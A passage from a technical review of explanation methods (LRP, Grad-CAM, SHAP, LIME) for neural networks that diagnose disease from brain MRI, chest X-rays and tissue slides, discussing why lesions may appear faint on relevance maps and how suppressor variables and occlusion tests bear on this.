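Multiple sclerosis damages the brain's white matter, and the damage appears as bright spots on FLAIR scans, a common type of MRI. In *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* (2019), Eitel, Soehler and colleagues trained a network to tell 76 patients from 71 healthy people. Because this is a small sample for a deep network, they first trained it to recognise Alzheimer's disease on 921 other scans. This pre-training raised its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on patients and on healthy people) from 71% to 87%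 on a held-out 15% of the participants, or about 22 people.

The network has four convolutional layers and a linear output layer, and takes scans at two-millimetre resolution. Eitel and colleagues explained its predictions with the epsilon rule, using a very small ε of 0.001, and examined the four patients with the highest scores. Strong positive relevance surrounded the rear ends of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain. Relevance was negative around the front ends, even over lesions. Lesions that did not touch the ventricles often had negative relevance or none.

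Eitel and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to distinguish lesions by their location. Its linear output layer makes this possible because it can give each position in the brain its own weight, so the same lesion detector could count towards the diagnosis in one place and against it in another. The training data included at most about 65 patients, so the network may have seen few lesions in the less common places. If bright spots near the front of the ventricles also occur in healthy people, a low or negative weight there would be correct.

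Inhibition from healthy white matter could also explain some of the observations, but not all of them. The network uses exponential linear units (ELUs) instead of ReLUs. An ELU leaves positive sums unchanged and turns a negative sum $z$ into $e^z - 1$, so a strongly inhibited neuron still has a small negative activation. If J in the example network were an ELU, its sum of −0.1 for a lesion of strength 4.9 would become −0.095 instead of zero, and LRP-0 would give the lesion a relevance of about 4.7. A lesion of strength 2 would still get 0.63. Inhibition would therefore leave an isolated lesion with weak positive relevance, which might look like none on the heatmap. It would not make the relevance negative, because that requires the lesion's own paths to the output to lower the score on balance.

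The overall figures show that the network did respond to lesions. Lesions received 9.7% of the positive relevance in patients and 5.2% across all participants, although they filled only 0.41% of the volume in the training scans. But these totals leave out negative relevance and combine all locations, so high relevance in a few lesions at the back of the ventricles could hide many isolated lesions that received none.

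Eitel and colleagues also made maps with gradient times input, and these looked very similar to the LRP maps. This is weak evidence that the LRP maps are right, because with such a small ε the two methods are closely related and probably share many errors.

A more informative step was to replace every lesion with the average brightness of nearby healthy white matter and retrain the network. Balanced accuracy fell to 70%, and relevance moved to the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, and to areas with few lesions, such as the fornix. The scans therefore contain signs of the disease besides visible lesions. However, retraining produces a different network, and this test removed all the lesions at once. Filling in one isolated lesion at a time and rerunning the original network would show whether that lesion had raised the score.

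### Small findings on X-rays and tissue slides

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared radiologists with seven explanation methods, including LRP, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion. The networks came from three families and were trained on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Each prediction combined 30 networks. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test images, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

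The study used two measures. Intersection over union is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is how often a map's strongest pixel falls inside the first radiologists' outline. Saporta and colleagues calculated both only for findings that the network had detected, so that its diagnostic errors would not lower the explanation's scores.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap averaged about a quarter lower than the second group of radiologists'. The gap was largest for lung lesions, which include nodules. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, Grad-CAM's overlap for lung lesions was 76% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 66% lower. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56% higher than theirs. The journal version of *Benchmarking saliency methods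 for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) reports that the gap was largest for findings that were smaller or had more complex shapes.

Part of this gap follows from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, because a blurred edge reduces overlap more for a small finding. A ten-pixel margin around an opacity 100 pixels wide gives an overlap of 0.69, but the same margin around a ten-pixel nodule gives 0.11. Blurring affects the hit rate less because it uses a single point, and lung lesions still had the lowest hit rate. However, a point that is off by half a grid cell can miss a nodule and still hit a large opacity.

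The analysis by size covers only Grad-CAM, so it doesn't show how much lesion size affects LRP. Saporta and colleagues also say it is difficult to tell whether the network or the explanation caused the poor localisation. Some of their results suggest that the network matters. Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident, and combining 30 networks gave better overlap than the best single network for all ten findings.

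The results for medical devices such as tubes and wires suggest the opposite. The network detected them very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 means perfect separation of images with and without a device. Yet the strongest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. If the network had used just the tip of a tube, the map would overlap little with the whole device, but its strongest point could still fall on the device. Either the map highlighted the wrong place, or the network often recognised devices from something nearby.

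Later work on tissue slides has similar limits. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, SHAP and two versions of LIME on three networks and 2,847 image patches on which pathologists had marked the tumour. LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple linear model to the network's output. The table gives the overlap for the most accurate network and the average faithfulness across all three. Faithfulness is the average drop in the predicted probability as da Silva removed the highest-ranked pixels.

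| Method | Overlap with the marked tumour | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

SHAP was the most faithful method but came third on overlap, possibly because da Silva used the absolute values of its attributions. Healthy lymphocytes tended to receive low or negative attributions, and taking absolute values makes strongly negative attributions in healthy tissue look like evidence for the tumour.

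Da Silva also excluded maps in which less than 5% of the pixels exceeded the threshold, considering them uninformative. On a patch 96 pixels wide, 5% is a spot about 24 pixels across, so a map that correctly marked only a cluster of tumour cells 20 pixels wide would be excluded. Results by size would be hard to interpret in any case, because each patch shows an area of tissue less than a tenth of a millimetre across. A metastasis one millimetre across would span about eleven patches, and most of the patches inside it would contain only tumour.

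LIME gave low values everywhere in these uniform patches, because hiding one part of the tumour changes the model's output little when the rest remains visible. A map can therefore be faint even when the disease fills the whole image.

### Early disease

Böhle and colleagues were concerned about early Alzheimer's disease, but they did not train their network on the earliest cases. They selected participants by the Clinical Dementia Rating, counting people with a score of 0 as healthy and those above 0.5 as having Alzheimer's disease. They left out people at exactly 0.5, the level for very mild or questionable dementia. They used 969 scans from 193 patients and 151 healthy people, and the network classified 88% of the test scans correctly.

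Böhle and colleagues made maps with the alpha-beta rule at five values of β, from 0 (the z+ rule) to 1 (alpha-2-beta-1). The maps became sparser as β increased. To check the maps against anatomy, they compared the relevance in the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, with its volume. Correctly classified patients with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there. The correlation was −0.56 at β = 0 and −0.36 at β = 1, so the shared variance fell from 31% to 13%. For Guided Backpropagation, the correlation was close to zero.

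They took this result as support for low values of β. It fits their argument, but a higher β also makes maps noisier overall, which would weaken the correlation even if no small signals were lost. The hippocampus is also a poor stand-in for a small lesion, because it contains thousands of voxels and shrinkage can affect much of it.

The results also depend on how regions are ranked. Böhle and colleagues ranked them by total relevance, by relevance per voxel, and by gain, which is a region's relevance divided by its average in healthy people. The first two rankings were fairly stable when β changed, but the ranking by gain was not. At high β, healthy people have almost no relevance in some regions, so the division can produce very large values and rank a very faint region first. For example, a region with a relevance of 0.2 in a patient and an average of 0.001 in healthy people has a gain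 of 200, while a region with a relevance of 1.0 and an average of 0.1 has a gain of only 10.

Böhle and colleagues recommended repeating these measurements in people with mild cognitive impairment, a stage between normal ageing and dementia. Total relevance depends on the network's score, so raw values can be misleading when comparing stages. Suppose the network gives a patient with dementia a score of 8 and a person with mild impairment a score of 2, and the hippocampus supplies a quarter of each. Its relevance is then 2 in the first person and 0.5 in the second, although its share is the same. Researchers who compared only the raw values could wrongly conclude that the explanation loses the early signal. In the 2019 maps, healthy people whom the network had mistaken for patients had relevance in similar places to real patients but less of it, perhaps partly because of lower scores.

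In *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025) studied subtle changes in healthy ageing, using networks that estimate a person's age from brain scans. Participants were 18 to 82 years old, and the study excluded people with strokes, brain tumours or extensive lesions, so most of the changes were mild. LRP relevance followed many known signs of ageing, most strongly in the ventricles, which expand as the brain shrinks. The correlation between ventricle volume and relevance was up to 0.69.

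The exception was perivascular spaces, narrow, fluid-filled channels along blood vessels that become more extensive with age. Their volume correlated with age at 0.40 in this study, so they could have helped the networks. But on T1-weighted scans, the standard type for anatomy, voxels in these spaces had no more relevance than the brain's average. On FLAIR scans they had more than the brain's average, but not more than the average of the voxels with positive relevance. White matter hyperintensities, bright patches also linked to disease of the small blood vessels, had passed this stricter test in an earlier study by the same group.

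Hofmann and colleagues considered several explanations for finding no increase in relevance at perivascular spaces. Fluid has a value close to zero on T1-weighted scans, so LRP may give it no relevance even if the network uses it. They therefore widened the marked areas by one and two voxels to include the edges of the spaces, but still found no increase. Another possibility is that perivascular spaces and white matter hyperintensities usually occur together, so the networks could get the same information from the hyperintensities, which are more visible. The link with age may also be too subtle for the networks to have learned. Inhibition from the surrounding tissue could produce the same result, and the study does not separate this explanation from the others. Erasing the perivascular spaces from a scan and estimating the age again would at least show whether the networks used them.

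### Lesions that differ between patients

Many neuroimaging studies average their maps over patients, which reduces noise but favours signals that occur in the same place in everyone. To show how much patients can differ, Böhle and colleagues picked two people whom the network had classified as having Alzheimer's disease with a probability above 90% and whose maps were as different as possible. The relevance was mainly in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, in one patient, while much of it was in the frontal lobe in the other. An average of the two maps would show both areas at about half their strength and would not describe either patient.

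The problem is greater when nobody knows where to look. About 30% of people with temporal lobe epilepsy have no visible abnormality on a routine MRI scan. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for MRI-Negative Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, trained a network on scans of 101 such patients and 101 healthy people. It classified 76% of them correctly, so the scans do seem to contain some sign of the disease. To find out where, the study used the epsilon rule with an ε of 10⁻⁸ and combined the patients' maps into one. The group value of a voxel $v$ is

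$$R_{\text{group}}(v) = N_{\text{pos}}(v) \times \sum_i R_i(v)$$

where $R_i(v)$ is the voxel's relevance in patient $i$ and $N_{\text{pos}}(v)$ is the number of patients in whom it is positive.

This formula penalises a lesion that occurs in only one patient. If a voxel has a relevance of 6 in one patient and 0 in the other 100, its group value is 1 × 6 = 6. A voxel with a relevance of 0.03 in all 101 patients has a group value of 101 × 3.03, or about 306. A simple average would rank the lesion higher, at 0.059 against 0.030, but in the group map it is about 51 times weaker than the background.

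Wang and colleagues then rescaled the group map to run from 0 to 1 and ranked 111 brain regions by the proportion of their voxels above a threshold. They found that the choice of threshold had a very large effect. Raising it from 0.545 to 0.550 reduced the average proportion of a region's voxels above the threshold from 78% to 15%. The rankings at these two thresholds were almost the reverse of each other, with a rank correlation of −0.86, and their top twenty regions did not overlap.

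Nearly two thirds of the average region's voxels must therefore have values between 0.545 and 0.550. A region ranks low at 0.545 if many of its voxels lie below this band, and high at 0.550 if many lie above it. The reversal suggests that the regions with the most voxels above the band also had the most below it, perhaps because they contained strong positive and negative relevance side by side. The ranking changed little between thresholds above 0.555. The main results use 0.55, where nine of the top ten regions are in the temporal lobe or its inner structures. This agrees with what doctors know about the disease, but the ranking may partly reflect where relevance varies most.

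The group map also combines patients whose seizures start on different sides of the brain. The amygdala scored higher on the left, and part of the middle temporal gyrus scored higher on the right. Wang and colleagues did not know the side for some patients and warn against using these differences to locate where seizures start. If half the patients had an abnormality on the left and half on the right, the group map would show abnormalities on both sides, even if no patient had both.

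Dividing the brain into atlas regions adds another source of error. This method relies on the same position corresponding to the same anatomy in everyone. Eitel and colleagues used only linear transformations, such as shifting, rotating and scaling, to align their scans, so a small lesion near a boundary could count towards the wrong region. Non-linear alignment, which Böhle and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used, matches the anatomy more closely but can deform the brain strongly, especially in patients. Hofmann and colleagues avoided much of this problem for grey matter by measuring relevance within each person's own anatomy. They still used one total for each region, which they note ignores how relevance is spread within it.

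When lesions vary in position, aligning the maps on the lesions would be more informative than aligning them on the brain. A researcher could crop the area around each lesion, average the crops, and compare the result with healthy tissue at the same position in other people. This requires outlines of the lesions, which the multiple sclerosis study had. Epilepsy patients with normal-looking scans have no visible lesion to outline, so their individual maps would need another check, such as whether surgery at the highlighted spot stopped the seizures.

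### Choosing a rule in practice

In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) reviewed about 409 neuroimaging studies from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers often choose an explanation method without considering its weaknesses. The LRP studies in this section mostly use different rules.

| Study | Condition | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Böhle and colleagues | Alzheimer's disease | Mainly z+, with β up to 1 for comparison |
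| Eitel and colleagues | Multiple sclerosis | Epsilon, ε = 0.001 |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Normal ageing | A preset combination of rules |
| Wang and colleagues | Epilepsy with normal-looking MRI | Epsilon, ε = 10⁻⁸, with only positive relevance kept at shortcut connections |

The 2019 studies of Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis share several authors, but the Alzheimer's study used the z+ rule and the multiple sclerosis study used the epsilon rule. The z+ rule gives no negative relevance when the score is positive, so it could not have shown that some multiple sclerosis lesions counted against the diagnosis. It would have left those lesions blank or shown them as weak support.

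Different attribution rules can produce very different maps from the same network. In *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, Hathalia, Elegbede and Liu (2026) applied 13 versions of LRP and two of deep Taylor decomposition to small networks for chest X-rays. For a patient with pneumonia in the lower lung, z+ and deep Taylor decomposition with bounded pixel values highlighted the affected area most clearly, while the epsilon rule spread relevance across and beyond the lungs. When COVID-19 was added as a possible class, alpha-2-beta-1 gave a visibly weaker map of the same X-ray.

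This map's faintness arose in the last step to the pixels or in the scaling of the colours, not in the deeper layers, so it does not show that inhibition hid a lesion. The comparison included another version of alpha-2-beta-1 that differed only in the rule for the pixels, and its map was speckled rather than weak. Both versions passed the same relevance down to the first convolutional layer. Hathalia and colleagues also mention the rule's formula and the scaling as possible causes.

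These networks are not a good test for small lesions. They take images of only 64 by 64 pixels, so a nodule ten pixels wide on a 224-pixel X-ray would shrink to about three pixels. Their last convolutional features have a receptive field ten pixels wide, so more distant tissue can affect the nodule's signal only in the fully connected layers.

Hathalia and colleagues also measured how well each map overlapped with the lungs, and the best methods reached about 0.77. As they point out, this overlap shows whether relevance stays inside the lungs, not whether it falls on the disease. An accurate map of a small lesion therefore scores poorly. If a lesion fills 2% of the lungs, a map that marks exactly the lesion scores 0.02, while a map that colours both lungs evenly scores 1.

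## Whether a missing signal is an error of the explanation

When a lesion is visible in a scan but faint on the heatmap, it is tempting to blame the explanation method. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The lesion is present in the image.
2. The network uses the lesion.
3. The lesion has a large effect on the output.
4. The map gives the lesion little relevance.

The argument that a map is wrong because it shows a lesion only faintly assumes that the network used the lesion. The clinical studies had good evidence that the lesions were present and that the maps were faint, but usually much less evidence about how the network used the lesions.

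### Testing the premises

A radiologist's outline or a biopsy can show that the patient has a lesion. But the network receives a processed copy of the scan, and shrinking the image may nearly erase a small lesion. Anyone who argues that an explanation is wrong to omit the lesion should therefore check whether the lesion is still present in the network's input.

A correct diagnosis doesn't show that the network uses the lesion, since the network may have relied on something else. Finding a unit that responds to the lesion isn't enough either, because later layers may ignore its output. Changing the lesion and checking whether the score changes gives better evidence. Even then, "use" can be ambiguous. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) question whether a model "uses" a feature that it only subtracts from another one.

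For a lesion in an inhibitory surround, the argument usually fails because the lesion has too little effect on the score. In the example network, covering the lesion lowers the score by only 1. Its z+ relevance is also 1, so the lesion is faint on the map because its effect in this image is small.

"Little relevance" also needs a standard of comparison, because a small lesion can have a low total and still stand out per pixel.

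Sometimes all four premises hold. One example is the version of J that detects a black lesion, with the neuron K removed so that the score is J's activation of 1. Replacing the lesion with healthy tissue lowers the score to 0, so the whole prediction depends on the lesion. LRP-0 gives the lesion no relevance because its pixel value is zero, so the map is wrong.

The texture neuron M is a harder case. If the lesion contributes −6 to M and the surround +7, the lesion's LRP-0 relevance is zero, as described earlier. Covering the lesion switches J off but raises M from 1 to 7, so the score rises from 10 to 15 even though the map is blank there. Yet making the lesion 1% stronger leaves the score at exactly 10, so zero is correct for small changes.

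The argument therefore needs another premise, that relevance should measure the same effect as the test. If covering a lesion that the map misses has a large effect, the map is a poor guide to the effect of covering it, but it may still be a good guide to the effect of small changes.

### Faithful maps that do not find lesions

An attribution map can describe the network accurately and still be useless for finding lesions. If a classifier recognises pneumonia from a marker that portable X-ray machines leave on the image, an accurate map highlights the marker.

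The network may also use only some of the lesions. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), which presents test problems for explanation methods, points out that a model may need only some of the informative pixels, and that a map of just those pixels is equally correct. For example, if a patient has five lesions and the classifier uses only the two largest, a perfect explanation would mark only those two. A better propagation rule could not find the other three. A doctor who needs to count lesions would do better with a network trained to outline them.

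Haufe and colleagues similarly argue that no single explanation can serve both a developer and a physician. A developer may want to know every input the network uses, in order to remove the rest. A physician may want to know whether the network relies on anything without biological relevance.

### Suppressor variables

A faithful map can also highlight places that contain no sign of disease. A suppressor variable is an input that is unrelated to the target but helps a model remove noise from another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate this with an example that goes back to work by Haufe and colleagues in 2014. The signal $z$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. One input measures the signal plus a disturbance $\eta$, and the other measures only the disturbance:

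$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = z$$

On its own, $x_2$ predicts the class no better than chance. Subtracting it from $x_1$ recovers the class perfectly.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose the normal level of a physiological marker differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex diagnoses the disease more accurately. A clinician who saw that sex influenced the model could wrongly conclude that sex was a risk factor.

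The suppressor can even have the larger weight. When the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated, the weights of the best linear classifier have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in $x_1$ as in $x_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as that of the informative input.

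The 2023 analysis shows that gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor non-zero relevance. Faithfulness tests don't reveal the problem, because removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse.

One remedy is the activation pattern, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the two-input example, this covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of brain connectivity, uses this method to interpret its prediction models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to non-linear models by fitting a linear model around one data point and converting its weights, and reports fewer false positives on the *XAI-TRIS*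 problems.

Because the covariance comes from many images, this approach works best when the signal is in the same place in each one. In the original *XAI-TRIS* tests, two earlier pattern-based methods did worse when the signal's position varied between images. Most lesions would cause the same difficulty because their position also varies.

### Tests with suppressors in images

The 2021 study tested explanations of linear classifiers on images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class was in the upper left and upper right. On the example maps, LRP gave the lower left corner, which held only signal, much less relevance than the upper right corner, which held only the distractor.

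Wilming and colleagues take this as a sign that LRP mainly shows how the classifier extracts the signal from the distractor, not where the signal is. On that interpretation, the faint corner is an error only if the map was meant to locate the signal.

*XAI-TRIS* moved on to non-linear problems, with T-shaped and L-shaped figures on a noisy background of 64 by 64 pixels. When the noise is smooth, background pixels carry information about the noise that covers the figure, so they can act as suppressors. Most of the sixteen explanation methods did worse on smooth noise than on noise that was independent at each pixel.

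But suppressors may not explain the whole decline. The experimenters chose the strength of the figure separately for each background to keep the networks accurate, and in three of the four tasks the figure was weaker on smooth noise. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, beat nearly all the methods in two of the tasks with smooth noise. This makes sense because the figure has the sharpest edges in those images.

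### The lesion detector as a contrast detector

The two-input example has the same structure as J. Suppose the lesion pixel has a brightness of 6 and each of the hundred surround pixels has a brightness of 5. If J has a weight of 1 for the lesion pixel and −0.01 for each surround pixel, the contributions are 6 and −0.05 each, as before. J is then the lesion's brightness minus the surround's average brightness, or 6 − 5 = 1.

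LRP-0 still gives 6 to the lesion and −5 to the surround through J, and z+ gives 1 and 0. But the surround's negative relevance is now a correction for brightness rather than evidence against the disease from healthy-looking tissue. If a longer exposure makes every pixel brighter by 2, J's activation stays at 1 and the z+ values stay at 1 and 0, while the LRP-0 values change to 8 and −7. In this reading, the 5 units that z+ leaves out were general brightness and not part of the lesion's signal.

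J's weights are the same under both readings, so which one is correct depends on the data. If the surround is equally bright in patients and healthy people, it is a suppressor. If it tends to be brighter in healthy people, its brightness is evidence of health, which is closer to what Böhle and colleagues had in mind. A researcher can check this by comparing the brightness of the tissue in the two groups, excluding lesions.

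The z+ rule works well here only because the lesion is brighter than its surround. To detect a lesion with a brightness of 5 in a surround of 6, J has to subtract the lesion from the surround. The surround is then an excitatory input and the lesion an inhibitory one, so z+ gives all of J's relevance to the surround and none to the lesion. LRP-0 gives 6 to the surround and −5 to the lesion. Although the network has detected the lesion, a reader would see a blank spot there with z+ and a negative one with LRP-0.

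The Deep Taylor rule for pixels partly corrects this. If brightness ranges from 0 to 10, the lesion gets 5/11 of J's relevance, or about 0.45.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a related effect in trained networks. When they added a translucent watermark that brightened part of each photograph, the LRP maps gave that area more relevance. They then repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that the pictures contained the same information but darker pixels had higher numbers. This time the epsilon rule gave the area less relevance, while the alpha-beta rule still gave it more.

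### Describing the model or the data

Haufe and colleagues propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By this standard, any relevance assigned to a suppressor is a false positive. Others hold that an explanation should describe the model, including any input it subtracts.

One reason to describe the model is that suppressors can cause failures. If an imaging artefact brightens the tissue around the lesion from 5 to 6, J stops activating and the network misses the lesion. A developer would get no warning of this from a map with zero relevance on the surround.

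Methods based on association can also highlight inputs that the model does not use. Suppose a second lesion always appears with the first and is equally bright, but its weight in the network is zero. Both lesions have the same covariance with the output, so the activation pattern would highlight both, although removing the second would not change the output. Wilming and colleagues mention a 2020 paper in which Janzing and colleagues defend the version of SHAP that does not account for correlations between inputs.

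Haufe and colleagues reply that we can know an input influences the model without knowing what role the input plays. A hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex because it discriminates, or because doing so removes the influence of sex from another input. The two cases call for opposite responses, and an ordinary relevance map doesn't distinguish them.

The two sides also consider different changes, and whether the surround matters depends on the change. If the exposure increases, the lesion and the surround brighten together and J stays the same. Covering only the surround raises J from 1 to 6.

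To decide whether a map misrepresents the network, one has to compare the map with the network itself. A reader who wants to learn about the disease also needs to know how the highlighted inputs relate to it in the data.

The watermark experiments raise doubts about whether the maps accurately describe even the model. Clark and colleagues trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. The watermark appeared on 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images in the first, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained under the first condition learned to rely on the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

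The maps hardly reflected this difference. Across the first two conditions, the type of training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in the watermarked area's relevance, while the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly respond to conspicuous features of the image, whatever the network has learned.

That conclusion may be too strong. The study used absolute relevance, so it could not show whether the watermark counted for or against an animal. It also didn't compare each map with the watermark's effect on the score for that image. The networks trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when half the images had one, with the area under the curve falling from 0.90 to 0.87. The watermark therefore affected them, so some of its relevance was probably justified.

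### Covering the lesion and its surround

The most direct check is to cover the lesion twice, once with its surround visible and once with the surround covered too. The table shows the scores for four versions of the example network. Covering a region sets its contributions to zero.

| Network | Nothing covered | Lesion covered | Surround covered | Both covered | Lesion's effect, with / without surround |
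|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active detector, inhibitory surround | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 / 6 |
| Silent detector, inhibitory surround | 8 | 8 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 / 4.9 |
| No lesion detector | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Active detector, neutral surround | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 / 6 |

LRP assigns the lesion no relevance whether the detector is silent or missing, so the maps are identical. The second test distinguishes the two cases. A blank map is correct about the actual image in both, but only the network with the silent detector could respond to the same lesion in other surroundings.

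As with any occlusion test, a second lesion can hide the effect of the first, and the result depends on what replaces the covered pixels. For example, if J is a contrast detector and the experimenter fills the surround with its average brightness of 5 instead of black, J stays at 1 and the test shows no inhibition.

### Inserting artificial lesions

Inserting lesions of increasing size and strength shows when the network begins to respond. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) offers a template for this. It adds three to five artificial lesions to slices of real brain scans and records which pixels they change. A single setting makes the lesions whiter, which makes classification and explanation easier.

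*EXACT* (2024), a platform for testing explanation methods, includes these images and summarises the main result, that deeper pre-training of the network led to better explanations. A poor map of a lesion can therefore result partly from how the network was trained.

A researcher could test for lost signals by varying a signal's size and strength separately and comparing the change in score with the change in relevance. In the earlier comparison of small and wide signals, a single abnormal pixel contributing +3 left J inactive, so a blank map is correct for the one-pixel lesion. A second such pixel would give J an activation of 6 − 4.95 = 1.05. If the score then rises but the map stays blank, the explanation has lost the signal.

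Relevance on an inserted lesion is weaker evidence that the explanation works, because the watermark experiments show that a conspicuous addition can attract relevance even when the network never saw anything like it in training. Inserting a harmless shape of the same size and brightness would provide a comparison. Artificial lesions also lack the changes that disease causes in nearby tissue, so a network may respond differently to real ones.

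### Separating positive and negative relevance

As with the sparse maps, keeping separate totals of positive and negative relevance can reveal cancellation. In the example with M, the lesion's zero relevance splits into +6 through J and −6 through M, whereas a lesion that the network ignores has zero in both totals. This check can't recover anything from a silent neuron, and it doesn't help with a z+ map of a positive score, which contains no negative relevance.

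Large totals do not prove that the lesion matters, either. We could add two identical neurons that each receive 6 from the lesion, and connect one to the output with a weight of +1 and the other with a weight of −1. Their effects always cancel, so the network computes the same function, but the lesion's totals under LRP-0 would rise from +6 and −6 to +12 and −12. The totals for a lesion are therefore most informative when compared with those for healthy tissue in the same network.

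### Starting from a hidden unit

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* describes a way to follow one part of the network at a time. At a chosen layer, the method keeps the relevance of one channel and sets the rest to zero, then continues down to the pixels with the usual rules. For LRP-0 without biases, the step is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j$$

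where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to the chosen channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. Choosing J gives the lesion 6 and the surround −5. K's positive relevance no longer hides the inhibition. Adding up the relevance inside the lesion's outline for each channel in turn shows which channels respond to the lesion and whether they support the class.

Starting the relevance pass from J's activation instead of the class score can also show where a signal disappeared. If J is active but the only neuron above it is inactive, J gets no relevance from the class score. A pass that starts at J still assigns the lesion a relevance of 6, so the network detected the lesion and a later layer dropped the signal. If J is inactive, this check finds nothing. The check also has the weaknesses of the propagation rule it uses, so with z+ the lesion would get 1 instead of 6.

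An explanation can be correct even if it assigns no relevance to an active detector. The concept relevance paper examines four VGG-16 channels that all respond to buttons or keys. All four were active for a photograph of a remote control, but two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, one for keyboard keys had negative relevance, and one had none. The channel without relevance was important for recognising typewriter keyboards. Likewise, an active lesion detector might have no relevance to one diagnosis but matter for another.

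Switching channels off tests whether the network needs them for a particular prediction. For a photograph of a safe with a watermark, the researchers set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another. The watermark helped the network recognise the safe but was not decisive.

The same paper tested whether people could use these explanations to tell if a black border around an image had affected a classifier. Each method had 25 participants, who didn't need any background in AI. Those given concept relevance maps and example images recognised 89% of the cases where the border mattered, but also saw an influence in 27% of the cases where it didn't. Those given Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, yet reported the highest confidence of any group.
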